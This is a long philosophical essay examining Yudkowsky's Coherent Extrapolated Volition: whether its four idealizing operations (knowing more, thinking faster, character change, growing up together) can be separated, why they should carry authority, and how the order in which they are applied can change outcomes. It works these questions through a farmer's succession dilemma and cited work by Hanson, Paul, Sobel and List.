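If members had simply averaged their views with equal influence, each group's mean would have stayed where it started, so averaging can't explain this. The more extreme members may have had more influence. People may also have heard new arguments, most of which would have been liberal in a group of liberals. If people respond to the number of claims, as they seemed to in the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, one-sided arguments would move them even if each was weak.

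Sunstein (2009) argues that separation keeps this process going, because a group that has cut itself off can discredit whatever outsiders know or think. He finds the same pattern in ordinary matters such as what people eat, how they judge their neighbours and where they live.

This result matters for CEV because the groups became more coherent internally and less coherent with each other. If an AI extrapolated Boulder and Colorado Springs as separate societies, growing up together might turn two vague volitions into two confident ones. Extrapolating them as one society might help, but the experiment didn't test this because no group mixed the two cities. A mixed group could still split in two under bounded confidence.

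The study is also weak evidence about growing up together. It is small, and a discussion is very different from decades of shared life, in which people marry across the divide or need each other's help. It also doesn't show whether discussion makes people nicer, because a more extreme view can be a better one. A few lukewarm opponents of slavery who met in 1800 and talked each other into abolitionism would also have polarized.

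### Whether there is anything to agree on

Yudkowsky hopes that growing up together will help people's wishes cohere. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think coherence is the wrong thing to look for. They criticise the view that members of a society share a deep, perhaps hidden, objective and disagree only because they misunderstand something. They think CEV is perhaps the purest version of this view. They cite Yudkowsky, along with Tessler and colleagues' 2024 work on an AI mediator, when discussing how hard it may be to find an objective that everyone's better self would endorse.

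Leibo and colleagues think that societies work despite fundamental disagreements that no argument would remove. Norms, courts and legislatures let people live together without sharing a goal. On this view, the useful question is how to keep these mechanisms working, including for people who lose a decision and might otherwise give up on the society.

They borrow an argument from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguishes "thin" moralities, which are abstract and supposedly universal, from the "thick" moralities of actual cultures. On this view, people learn their morality all at once rather than adding local customs to a shared human core, and breaking a purely local rule can feel just as bad as breaking one that every culture shares. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be thin, if it existed at all.

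Communities also have norms about which kinds of argument to accept. Many distrust long chains of hypotheticals, partly because people can hide self-serving motives in them. Two people who grew up under different norms might hear all the same arguments and still accept different ones. People learn from each other what counts as a good reason, so the social condition affects what "thought faster" would produce.

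Part of this criticism misreads Yudkowsky. In his thought experiment, cautious al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice they would want an atheist to follow if he were building a superintelligence. The programmers and the atheist agree only on a procedure, which is to extrapolate the whole world. The programmers accept it because they expect the world to see the light of Islam. Leibo and colleagues instead read the two sides as discovering that they agree on a single extrapolated volition, but Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such projects would have anything left to fight over.

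He also never claims that people must agree. When asked how the procedure forces individual volitions to cohere, he answered, "The dynamic doesn't force anything." Humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, and where people's wishes don't converge, the AI is meant to leave the options open.

If the first attempt produced no coherence, Yudkowsky would allow the AI to try a few other plausible definitions of what humanity "wants" and look for one that did. He adds safeguards, such as keeping the search small and having a Last Judge check the answer. Even so, a search that stops when it finds agreement is more likely to find it than a single attempt, so his position is not quite neutral.

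Leaving options open also doesn't settle a dispute that has to be settled. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that people who disagree can often coexist if there are enough resources. Two people who each want an apple have no quarrel if there are two apples, but if there is only one, they may need another way to decide. The institutions that Leibo and colleagues emphasise would have to provide it.

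Another option is to keep the disagreements in the definition. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the will of humanity as the set of every person's considered preferences about possible futures. They mention counting only the coherent preferences, or only those that come out of collective deliberation, but decline to do either. Their definition therefore includes unusual preferences, but a decision that affects everyone still requires some rule for combining all the preferences, and they don't commit to one.

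Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a problem for their own view, which is that shared norms can stabilise bad behaviour. Past societies thought slavery appropriate, and such a society might have settled its internal conflicts smoothly by ignoring the slaves. CEV at least gives people a reason to ask whether they would still accept an arrangement after growing up with everyone it affects. This seems like an advantage, even if one doubts that the answers would converge.

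### Growth or drift

Yudkowsky thinks that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he wants the extrapolation to discover which of today's normal practices people will later regard as crimes. He accepts that the results would shock people alive now, just as interracial marriage in the year 2000 would have shocked even most American abolitionists in 1800. He thinks the future is guaranteed to horrify us in some way, because things will get better.

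The economist Robin Hanson is less confident that such changes are improvements. In a September 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that culture, rather than DNA, sets most of the values people admire in those around them, and cites the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be. Values once changed slowly because nearly everything did. Over the last 150 years, the world economy has doubled roughly every twenty years, and youth movements have repeatedly pushed through large cultural changes.

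In his post, Hanson mainly asks why people who fear that the values of AIs will drift don't worry in the same way about human descendants. Many of them answer that reason is moving human morality towards moral truth. Hanson replies that, for many recent changes in moral views, nobody can point to the specific arguments that caused them and would also have persuaded our ancestors. He thinks values change because they are spread across many parts of the mind, and changes in the world alter those parts.

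If he is right, fifty simulated years of growing up together might mostly add fifty years of drift, and the AI would then treat the result as what people had really wanted. Their approval afterwards wouldn't help much, because they would judge the change by their new values and so tend to approve of it whether or not it was an improvement. Horror beforehand is no better as evidence, because people in 1800 might recoil from a moral improvement and from a mere change of fashion.

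Hanson's demand for arguments that would have persuaded our ancestors resembles Yudkowsky's idea of medium distance, since both depend on whether the earlier person could have reached the later view through reasons. But the demand may be too strict. Many people have dropped a prejudice after working beside someone for years, without hearing any new argument. They may have learned something hard to put into words, or they may just have got used to a colleague.

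An AI could also run the shared history several times, with different chance events. If values merely drift, the runs should often end with different values, and the AI would record this as spread and leave the matter open. This is the best defense of CEV against Hanson, but it works only if the drift is random. If rising wealth always pushes values the same way, all the runs might converge. A and B also converge in DeGroot's model, for reasons unrelated to truth. So the AI probably shouldn't act on a value that varies between runs, but a value that appears in all of them could still be a shared mistake.

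### The farmer among other families

The farmer might have stopped asking his daughter to come home after deliberating about character. But suppose he still wants her to take over, and he then lives for years among families who have settled the question differently.

Some of the change would come from age alone. At eighty he might care less about the land and more about having someone nearby who visits. If he stayed in his valley, he might also become more certain, because the other old men would agree with him and each would have a new story about a farm that strangers had ruined.

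If the farmer spent time with other farming families, he would see other ways of handing on a farm. One family sold theirs to a young couple and still goes back every autumn to help with the harvest. In another family, the son came home out of duty and has barely spoken to his father since. In a third, the father stopped asking his daughter to take over, and she did so at forty-five because she wanted to. If the farmer had wanted his own daughter to succeed him mainly because he had never seen anything else work, he might now be content to let her teach. Or he might fix on the third family and decide that he only has to be patient.

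He may not listen to all of them equally. He might ignore the family that sold because they seem too foreign to him, but learn from one that kept the land and rented it out. After knowing the family that rented for a few years, he might be able to consider selling. The order in which he met these people could therefore matter a good deal.

His daughter would be growing up too. Suppose he wants her to run the farm full-time, which we score as 0, and she wants never to farm, which we score as 1. If he gives her opinion a weight of 0.2 and she gives his 0.4, they will settle at 1/3, and perhaps she will farm for most of the week and teach for the rest. Both might sincerely say that this is what they want. If he had listened to her as much as she listened to him, they would have settled halfway. An AI that checked only whether they agreed would miss this unequal influence.

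If the farmer would still want his daughter to take over after thirty years in the valley, but not after thirty years among the other families, his volition has spread, and Yudkowsky's advice is to leave the options open. That is harder with a farm than with most things, because someone has to milk the cows in the meantime. The farmer could rent the land to his nephew for five years at a time, so that his daughter could still come back to it. But the nephew would love to farm it for good, and he might reasonably object that this protects her options at the expense of his.

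## Whether the four operations can be told apart

The farmer spent a week with his daughter and came home no longer caring who owned the land. During that week he learned a lot about her work, had time to think, and had someone to talk to. He may also have become a somewhat different man. Because the week involved something of all four operations, it's hard to say which of them changed his mind.

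Such mixtures are normal. Someone who thinks for a year also grows a year older. Even if his thoughts were sped up, so that he lived through a thousand years of thinking in one afternoon, he would probably end up with the habits of someone who had long lived alone. Growing up among other people also teaches a person new facts, as the farmer found when he saw how other families had handed on their farms. Even a change of character can bring information, since the farmer's daughter might tell a less controlling father things she now keeps to herself.

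The four conditions can be distinct even if their effects overlap. A doctor can compare a drug with an exercise programme even if both improve people's sleep and mood, and the AI can likewise tell the operations apart by what it changes directly in each.

The same approach separates growing older from becoming the person one wished to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will make him abandon his ideals, and asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if it does. Thirty more years might change his character in the way he fears, whereas the condition about character would change it only as he wishes. But this approach assumes that the AI can carry out each operation separately, which some kinds of learning make difficult.

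### Learning that changes the learner

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. Every vampire the person asks recommends it. But the person can't find out what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and will care about different things afterwards. The vampires may recommend it only because Dracula's bite changed what they want.

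Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and they could not have learned this any other way. She calls it personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. A transformative experience in her strict sense is both, and her main real-life example is having a first child.

The two kinds of change can occur separately. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people don't know what durian tastes like until they eat it, but eating it rarely changes anyone's life. But in the strict cases, Paul thinks the new knowledge "scales up into" the personal change. A new father can imagine things he couldn't imagine before, and what he discovers changes what he wants.

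Suppose an AI tries to work out what a childless man would want if he knew what fatherhood was like but his character stayed the same. If loving the child more than his work is part of what fatherhood is like, he can't fully know what it's like without changing in that way. In that case, the man the AI is trying to model couldn't exist.

Most replies to Paul deny that people are so ignorant beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that this person's transformation may have happened earlier. Amy Kind thinks that the difference is one of degree, and that someone with a good enough imagination could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate,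 describes a meta-analysis which found that people predict their own feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones.

Others think that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that delights everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who chooses on this basis isn't choosing for himself, because he relies on the values other people assigned to the experience.

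These replies help an AI that only has to predict what someone would want, because it could learn from the reports of millions of parents. It would still have to compare each person with the right group. Sarah Moss points out that if half of all women found childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural did, a woman who might decline one couldn't assume her own chance was one half.

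But the AI can predict correctly without knowing which operation it has performed. If the childless man would be delighted to be a father, he may have learned that fatherhood is worth having, or he may have become someone who thinks so. Asking parents won't help, because they have all been through the same change, and the vampires' testimony about being a vampire has the same problem.

Standard decision theory suggests a stricter rule. Villiger explains that in this theory people choose by their present preferences, so a transformative choice is just a very uncertain one. The AI could keep the man's present preferences fixed and tell him how much sleep he'd lose and how often he'd see his friends. It would count any further shift as a change of character. This draws a clear line, but it excludes what many parents would call the most important thing they learned.

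Yudkowsky seems to lean towards this rule in his restatement of the proposal, where increased knowledge means knowledge of "declarative facts and expected outcomes". The taste of durian isn't a declarative fact. How the man would feel as a father might be an expected outcome, but the AI could describe that feeling to him without making him feel it.

The AI also can't avoid the problem by leaving out a short list of dramatic experiences. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformations happen gradually. A couple might go from a first coffee to forty years together without any single step that turned them into different people. So the AI can separate new knowledge from changed character fairly well when it can put the knowledge into words, but often can't when the person would have to live through something to learn it.

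### All sixteen combinations

Researchers who study public deliberation face a milder version of this problem. *Does talking matter?* says the effect of deliberation is hard to measure because organisers change several things at once, and it uses comparison groups to separate the effect of talking from that of information. Tabero, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change*, say that little is known about the specific effects of receiving information, reflecting on it alone, and discussing it online. These treatments roughly match three of Yudkowsky's four conditions. The fourth is harder to produce in an experiment because researchers cannot give volunteers the characters they wish they had.

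Experimenters usually separate several influences with a factorial design, which tests every combination of them. Four operations that the AI can either apply or leave out give $2^4 = 16$ versions of the person, from one left unchanged to one that undergoes all four. Yudkowsky's formula concerns only the version that undergoes all four. Comparing that version with the other fifteen would show which operations, alone or together, produced its answer.

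Two operations are enough to show how this works. The man in Yudkowsky's restatement wants revenge on the Capulet family. Let the strength of his wish be a number from 0 to 1, and suppose, with invented figures, that the AI finds this:

| | No extra reasoning | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| New facts | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The facts might be that feuds like his usually last for generations and kill people who had no part in them. The reasoning might be that his revenge would give the Capulets the same grievance against him that he has against them. Neither moves him much alone, but from the two together he can see that his revenge would probably get his own grandchildren killed.

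If the two effects simply added up, his wish would fall by 0.1 twice, to 0.6. It actually falls to 0.3. The difference is the interaction between the operations:

$$(0.3 - 0.7) - (0.7 - 0.8) = -0.3$$

The AI might now ask how much of the total fall of 0.5 was due to the facts. If it counts the facts first, they get −0.1 and the reasoning gets −0.4. If it counts the reasoning first, the shares are reversed. Averaging the two gives −0.25 each. That is a fair way to divide the credit, but the even split is a bookkeeping rule and tells the AI nothing new about the man. An extra −0.3 appears only when he has both, and neither operation has a better claim to it. With all four operations, the AI would have to average over 24 orders of counting. (The figures in the table stay the same whichever operation the AI counts first. Whether the man himself would turn out differently if the AI applied the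 operations in another order is a separate question.)

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If each operation removed an eighth of whatever was left of the wish, he would end at about 0.61, so the interaction would remain if we multiplied the effects instead of adding them. But if falling from 0.8 to 0.7 were as big a change in the wish as falling from 0.7 to 0.3, there would be no interaction. The AI would need a measure with a stable meaning, such as how much the man would give up for his revenge.

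One operation can also bring in some of another. The man can't learn that feuds kill bystanders without drawing a few conclusions from it, so "no extra reasoning" must mean an ordinary amount of reasoning. If the AI gives him an evening to take in the facts, their effect alone might be −0.1. If it gives him a month, the effect might be −0.3, and most of the interaction might disappear. In Paul's strict cases, nobody has the new knowledge and the old character, so the AI can't work out how much each change contributed.

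### What a failed test suggests

If the AI can fill in most of the sixteen combinations, the pattern of results may show what a want depended on. The simplest patterns are those in which one operation alone removes the want and none of the other three does:

| Operation that removes the want | Likely diagnosis | Why the diagnosis could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | The want depended on a mistaken belief | The facts discouraged or changed the person without correcting anything |
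| More reasoning | The want conflicted with something else the person wants or believes | The person could have kept it and given up the other thing |
| Self-endorsed change of character | The want came from a desire the person disowns | The change also weakened motives the person approves of |
| Social development | The want depended on isolation, or on conformity to old surroundings | The person may only have conformed to new surroundings |

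A woman writing a novel for her own pleasure might lose heart when she learns how few novels anyone reads. She never expected many readers, so she had no mistake to correct. Reasoning can mislead in a different way, because an inconsistency doesn't show which of the conflicting wants is at fault, as the man whose preferences among pizzas were circular found.

Changing a person's character is risky because one trait can have many effects. Suppose a man who wishes he were less angry also campaigns against a factory that pollutes the river. If the AI makes him calm and he stops campaigning, it might conclude that he disowns the campaign. But perhaps he disowns only the anger, and had no other source of energy for the campaign. The AI could check by asking the calm man whether he still thinks the campaign is worthwhile. If he does, he has lost only the energy to pursue it. Even a desire that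 a person really does disown may be better than the ideal he prefers, as Huck Finn's conscience showed.

The social diagnosis is the weakest because its two main readings support opposite conclusions about the want. A want that disappears in company may have lasted only because nobody had questioned it, or it may have been sound and the person gave in to the others.

Experiments support both readings to some extent. *Small Differences that Matter* (2014) reports discussions in Geneva about extending foreigners' political rights. Opinions changed most when participants didn't have to take a position at the start, but the researchers recorded no learning, and group influence had the greatest effect, which looks like conformity. The evidence in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), from 617 people in 116 groups, is more mixed. The support people expressed in discussion strongly predicted how their group's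 opinion shifted. The link was stronger when they justified their statements well, but not when their arguments were new.

The quality of the justifications shouldn't have mattered if people were merely following the majority, and their novelty probably should have mattered if people were learning things they had never heard. Perhaps people mainly adopt views that others can defend well. But the statements may also have reflected where the group was already heading, and so predicted the shift without causing it. The AI would face the same uncertainty unless it could rerun a simulated discussion with one speaker's arguments removed.

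More complicated patterns are harder to interpret. If the AI counts a want as surviving when its strength stays above 0.5, the wish for revenge survives facts alone and reasoning alone but fails when the two are combined, and no entry in the table fits that case. A want could also survive all fifteen changed versions because it belongs to a consistent, well-informed man who admires cruelty. That would show the want is deeply his, which is a reason to take it seriously as a fact about him but not to satisfy it.

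### Why the result should have any authority

Suppose the AI can separate the operations and finds that a want fails one of them. Someone could still ask why that should count against the want, since the person actually has it and the improved person is imaginary.

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why theories on which a person's good depends on his desires should improve those desires first. As Sobel summarises the argument, it makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right, and nobody would have that reason to repair it. Improving a man's desires looks just as pointless if they determine what is good for him. It makes sense if something else determines his good, but then his desires are only a way of detecting that other thing.

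Yudkowsky can't easily say that CEV is such an instrument, because he says in his restatement that nobody can find the wrongness of murder written in the stars or mountains. He identifies what is right, for a given person, with that person's extrapolated volition.

Enoch also thinks it isn't enough that improved desires give plausible verdicts, because many other theories could give the same ones. Lewis had pointed out that people already try to imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about value. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat someone who wants to revise this ordinary way of thinking. Sobel notes that many defenders of these theories present them as revisions of this kind, and Yudkowsky could probably do the same.

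Sobel gave a simpler reply of his own in 2009. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, someone might have him rinse his mouth between flavours, keep him equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. These steps make sure that he responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste he used beforehand, and they don't assume that there is a correct favourite apart from his liking. In the same way, information lets a person see what an option would be like. If he wants it only because he imagines it wrongly, his desire isn't for the option as it is.

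This seems to answer Enoch about information. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to get the answers he liked would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to find out. But the reply gives a reason for one kind of improvement and may not extend to the rest. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have missed that idealization can play very different roles in a theory of this kind. He thinks such theories do require idealizing people's attitudes, though not in the way most of their supporters think. If the roles differ, Enoch's question needs a separate answer for each of the four conditions.

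The reply works best for "knew more", but it has trouble with experiences that change the person. Sobel mentions first kisses. Someone who has had many can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. If only a changed person can see an option accurately, then seeing it accurately is no longer separate from wanting different things.

"Thought faster" gets partial support, because working out where a plan leads gives a better view of it. But the man with the circular preferences may know exactly how all three toppings taste and still be inconsistent. Sobel mentions a second rationale that might fit this case better, which is that desires deserve more authority when reason has shaped them as far as it can. Sobel sets it aside because most defenders don't seem to have had it in mind.

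The reply covers a change of character only where the trait distorts someone's view. If hatred makes Fred imagine that Steve is more dangerous than he is, removing the hatred corrects Fred's picture of Steve. But Fred could picture Steve's death with perfect accuracy and still want it. Watson's doubt about why second-order desires should take priority applies here too, and Sobel cites a similar complaint by the philosopher Michael Smith.

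Sobel's article also discusses Enoch's assumption that these theories should start by giving authority to all of a person's actual desires, since otherwise the person's good might be alien to him. Sobel objects that this would include desires from which the person is himself alienated, which counts in favour of Yudkowsky's condition. If we consult Fred's desires so that his good will suit him, a hatred he has wanted to be rid of for years is a poor guide to that good. This is a reason to discount the hatred, but it doesn't justify giving authority to everything else the less hateful Fred would want.

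"Had grown up farther together" has the least support. Other people can improve someone's view of his options. Sobel points out that nobody finds it alienating to ask locals which restaurants are good, and the farmer could learn from other families in the same way, but that would count as knowing more. It's unclear whether the other effects of living among neighbours for thirty years would remove distortions from his judgement or add them.

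Yudkowsky's restatement gives a more general rationale: "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." The AI therefore needs a description of valid directions of change, but the three he gives there don't include social development. He earlier justified including it by saying that an isolated version of a person would never exist. That is a good reason to simulate people living among others, if the AI is going to simulate their futures at all, but it doesn't explain why those future people should overrule the present ones.

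Fairness may be a different kind of reason to include others, since the farmer's decision affects his daughter and his nephew. But then they would have some influence because they have a stake in the farm, even if the farmer listened to them for thirty years and learned nothing about what he really wanted.

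## Where the operations conflict, and in what order to apply them

In the full formula, the same person undergoes all four operations. Yudkowsky mostly expects them to reinforce each other, since people who know more and think faster have fewer disagreements caused by mistakes. But one operation can also undo the effect of another, or change the person so much that the next one has a different effect.

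A problem arises when the first operation changes what the second one does. The result then shows order dependence, meaning that the same operations give a different answer in a different order. Opposite effects alone don't cause this. If new facts weaken a want by 0.3 and a change of character strengthens it by 0.1, the want ends up 0.2 weaker in either order.

### Trust, compassion, conformity and toughness

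A woman who runs a hardware shop checks every customer's references before giving credit. She dislikes how this makes her look at people and wishes she were more trusting. The AI knows that one in ten of the customers she would like to trust will never pay. If she learns this first, she may stop wishing to be more trusting, and the AI then has no ideal to carry out. If she becomes more trusting first, she may accept the unpaid debts so that she can treat the other nine customers decently.

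Either reaction is reasonable. Facts and trust also conflict in another way, because trusting someone partly means not checking on them. If an AI gave her a complete file on every customer, she would have nothing left to trust them about. It could tell her the general figure and withhold the files, but it would then be limiting what she knows to help her be the person she wants to be.

Reasoning can conflict with character in a similar way. A retired man visits a neighbour with dementia every Tuesday. He believes he should spend his time where it does the most good. His neighbour forgets each visit within the hour, while two children on the same street are struggling to read and would benefit for years from his help. If he thinks this through as he is now, he may stop visiting and conclude that his pity was only a bias towards whoever is in front of him. He would then have no wish to be more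 compassionate.

If he had first become as compassionate as he wished, he would probably decide that his principle about doing the most good was wrong. The argument is equally valid in both cases, but his character at the time determines whether he gives up the principle or the visits. The compassionate man is not resisting reason, since he has found the same contradiction and resolved it by giving up the principle.

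The conflict between society and reasoning is easiest to see when people conform. A member of a village council calculates that a new bridge will flood the lower fields. Everyone else wants the bridge, and after some years among them she wants it too, although nobody has found a mistake in her calculation. If she had lived among them first, she might never have done the calculation.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper about how AI systems change what people want, concludes that preferences on digital platforms spread less through direct persuasion than through patterns of exposure and coordination. Changes that spread this way can be good. The paper cites an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall without anyone having to win an argument. So an AI that discarded every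 change people couldn't justify would lose some good ones.

Finally, a group can change what its members wish to be. Suppose a young doctor wants to be gentle with her patients, but joins a ward where everyone admires toughness. Ten years later she wishes she were tougher still, and thinks her old ideal was naive. If the AI extrapolates her life on the ward before it asks who she wishes to be, it will make her tough. She will fully approve, but the direction of the change will have come from her colleagues, when it was supposed to come from her.

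Kanwal and Tran mention feminist and critical race scholarship on a more serious version of this problem. Unequal power can shape what people want in matters such as work, care, obedience and standing up for themselves. A woman who grew up among people who prize obedience in wives may sincerely wish to be more obedient, and more years among them could strengthen the wish. But the AI can't disregard an ideal just because it came from other people, since the doctor probably learned gentleness from someone too.

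### The farmer in two orders

Let $w$ be how far the farmer leans towards letting his daughter go, on a scale from 0 to 1. He lets her go if $w$ is at least 0.5, and $w$ starts at 0.4. Learning that she would be unhappy on the farm adds 0.2.

The effect of the change of character depends on where he stands. He admires both leniency and steadfastness. When he leans towards letting her go, he thinks of the matter as one of kindness to his daughter and wishes to be lenient. When he leans the other way, he thinks of his great-grandfather and wishes to be steadfast. In symbols, with $F$ for the facts and $C$ for the change of character:

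$$F(w) = w + 0.2, \qquad C(w) = \begin{cases} w + 0.2 & \text{if } w \ge 0.5 \\ w - 0.2 & \text{if } w < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

| Order | Start | After the first operation | After the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, then character | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | He lets her go |
| Character, then facts | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | He still wants her home |

In both orders he learns the same fact, it moves him by the same amount, and he becomes more like the person he wishes he were at the time.

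The order would matter only for a farmer who starts between 0.3 and 0.5, where the facts are enough to move him past the halfway point. One who starts at 0.5 or above becomes more lenient in either order. One who starts below 0.3 ends up where he began, because the facts don't move him past the halfway point and his new steadfastness cancels their effect.

Applying both operations together, a little at a time, doesn't avoid the problem, because the AI has to choose the size of the steps, and that choice can change the result. Suppose the AI alternates between them in quarter-sized steps of 0.05, starting with the facts. He goes from 0.4 to 0.45, back to 0.4, and so on, and ends at 0.4, because he hardens a little after each piece of news and never hears enough at once to cross the line. With half-sized steps, the first piece of news takes him to 0.5, and he ends at 0.8.

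More reasoning could remove the order dependence. If the farmer decided to be steadfast about the land but lenient with his daughter, the change of character would add 0.2 whatever his position was beforehand, and he would end at 0.8 in either order. If he decided instead that loyalty to the farm comes first, the change would always subtract 0.2, and he would end at 0.4 in either order.

Order may matter more for real people than it does in this model, because stating an opinion can change it. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If the AI first asked the farmer what sort of man he wanted to be, his answer might make him less open to the facts about his daughter. Survey answers also vary with the order of the questions, and some researchers model this with operations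 that give different results when their order is reversed.

### Consistent people and inconsistent committees

List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, worked out exactly when order can reverse a verdict in a simpler setting, where a person considers propositions one at a time. If what he has already accepted settles whether to accept the next proposition, he decides accordingly. Otherwise he accepts or rejects it as he is inclined to.

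List's example is close to the farmer's situation. Someone is inclined to accept that young people should be free to choose their own life plans after school, and that if so, compulsory national service isn't justifiable. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces crime among the young, and that if so, it is justifiable. Using only valid inferences, he can reach either conclusion, depending on where he starts. If he starts with freedom, he rejects national service and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he accepts national service and later has to deny that young people should be free to choose.

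List proves that order can turn acceptance of a proposition into rejection if and only if the person's starting inclinations contain a contradiction about it. If they are consistent but he hasn't drawn out everything they imply, order can still determine whether he accepts a proposition or leaves it open.

This is a good reason to repair inconsistencies early, but it doesn't fully protect someone who undergoes CEV, because the person's inclinations stay fixed in List's model, whereas the four operations change them. The farmer can be consistent at every moment and still prefer steadfastness at 0.4 and leniency at 0.6.

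The problem is worse for groups, whose decisions can depend on the order in which they vote. List describes three ministers who all oppose a tax increase. They agree that they can raise spending on any two of education, health and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three. Each minister wants a different two, so each item has a majority of two to one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the increase, approve the first two items that come up, and have to turn down the third. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three items and have to raise taxes, which they all oppose.

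Other rules share this defect with majority voting. If members may hold any consistent set of views, no rule can combine those views one proposition at a time, treat everyone equally, always reach a decision and guarantee the same result whatever the order of the propositions. So even if the AI extrapolated each person perfectly, the order in which it considered humanity's questions could affect the answers. List points out that this gives power to whoever sets the agenda.

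### Yudkowsky's ordering rules

A correspondent asked Yudkowsky whether the best volition might belong to a rare individual, and be what most people would come to want once they were wise enough. He replied by asking how the AI could know what counts as wiser. People can't ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they were already wiser, because they would need a definition to get there. (He makes the point with a made-up word: nobody can ask how they would define "flongy" if they were flongier.)

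But they can ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster. That wiser self can then choose a better definition, and the process can repeat until the definition stops changing. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's present self, with no hook from the sky to pull one up.

This puts knowledge and reasoning before ideals of character, at least when the ideal is wisdom. If the farmer follows the same order, he reaches 0.8 and lets his daughter go. That seems right, because his wish to be steadfast with her depended on not knowing how unhappy she would be.

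Repeating the operations until the result stops changing doesn't show that they began in the right order. If the farmer at 0.8 revises his character again, he reaches 1 and stays there. The farmer who changed character first is at 0.4 after learning the facts, and further revisions take him to 0.2 and then to 0. Some processes never settle, as with the man who alternated between strictness and leniency. Yudkowsky expects that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. If none clearly stands out, he is content with any of them, "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". That is less reassuring for the daughter, since the farmer's two end points lead to different outcomes for her.

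Before the AI extrapolates Fred's volition, it also has to ask which of his desires he wants included. If it asks the farmer this at 0.4, he may tell it to leave out his soft-heartedness. That has much the same effect as changing his character first, and he ends up wanting her home. If it asks him after he learns the facts, he may tell it to leave out his stubbornness instead.

Yudkowsky doesn't state which of these he means, but he writes that we may want things we "wouldn't want to want if we knew more, thought faster", which suggests asking the informed farmer. On that reading, his rules are consistent, and the facts come first in every case.

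Even then they don't settle the case, because they don't specify when the farmer should live among other people. Suppose thirty more years in his valley subtract 0.2, since the other old men all agree with him. Three orders put the facts before the change of character:

| Order | Values of $w$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, character, valley | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | He lets her go |
| Facts, valley, character | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | He still wants her home |
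| Valley, facts, character | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | He still wants her home |

He also ends at 0.2 in the other three orders, where the change of character comes before the facts, so he lets her go in only one of the six.

### Who could choose the order

Suppose the AI asks the farmer which order he prefers. If it asks him as he is now, his uninformed choice sets the order, and no later operation can correct it. If it asks an improved version of him, it must already have chosen an order to produce that version. The improved versions also tend to approve of how they came about, but a brainwashed man might be equally satisfied with his brainwashing. The farmer at 0.8 is glad that he learned the facts before deciding what kind of father to be, and the farmer at 0.4 is glad that he knew what he stood for before anyone appealed to his feelings.

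This circularity affects any theory in which an improved self determines what a person should value, because such a theory leaves no independent fact to check the procedure against. The farmer could accept an order of operations only if the self it produces would endorse that order, but almost any order would pass.

A second problem is indeterminacy, because the farmer probably has no opinion about the order, or has one that changes with his mood. Complete information won't necessarily help, since the farmers at 0.8 and 0.4 know the same things about his daughter. If every version of him thought for long enough, the orders might agree on some matters. For example, it is hard to imagine a remotely plausible version of him who wants his daughter to be miserable for no reason. But the orders may still disagree about whether she should come home.

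The remaining problem is passivity. Suppose the farmer has finished every improvement, and his only rule is to do what his ideal self would do. He is now that self, so he has nobody left to consult. He has to make a decision rather than find out what he would decide. If he has to make decisions himself at the end, it isn't obvious why he couldn't have made some of them himself at the beginning.

One response is to treat every improved self as an adviser rather than as the standard. The farmer can learn what he would want after various changes and give each version of himself as much weight as he chooses. If a version he once thought ideal turned out to be cruel, he could reject it. He can still make ordinary mistakes, such as thinking the farm will make money when it won't. But on this view he partly creates his values in making these choices, so nobody could have predicted the right answer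 from his present psychology alone.

Yudkowsky partly agrees with this. He writes that CEV has no moral authority, and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He also thinks people should work out their own philosophies, since otherwise they might one day ask their volitions a question and get back, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." But he doesn't want the AI to be an adviser. He guesses that arguing with people, or even showing them its reasoning, would hurt them, so he would rather have it help quietly.

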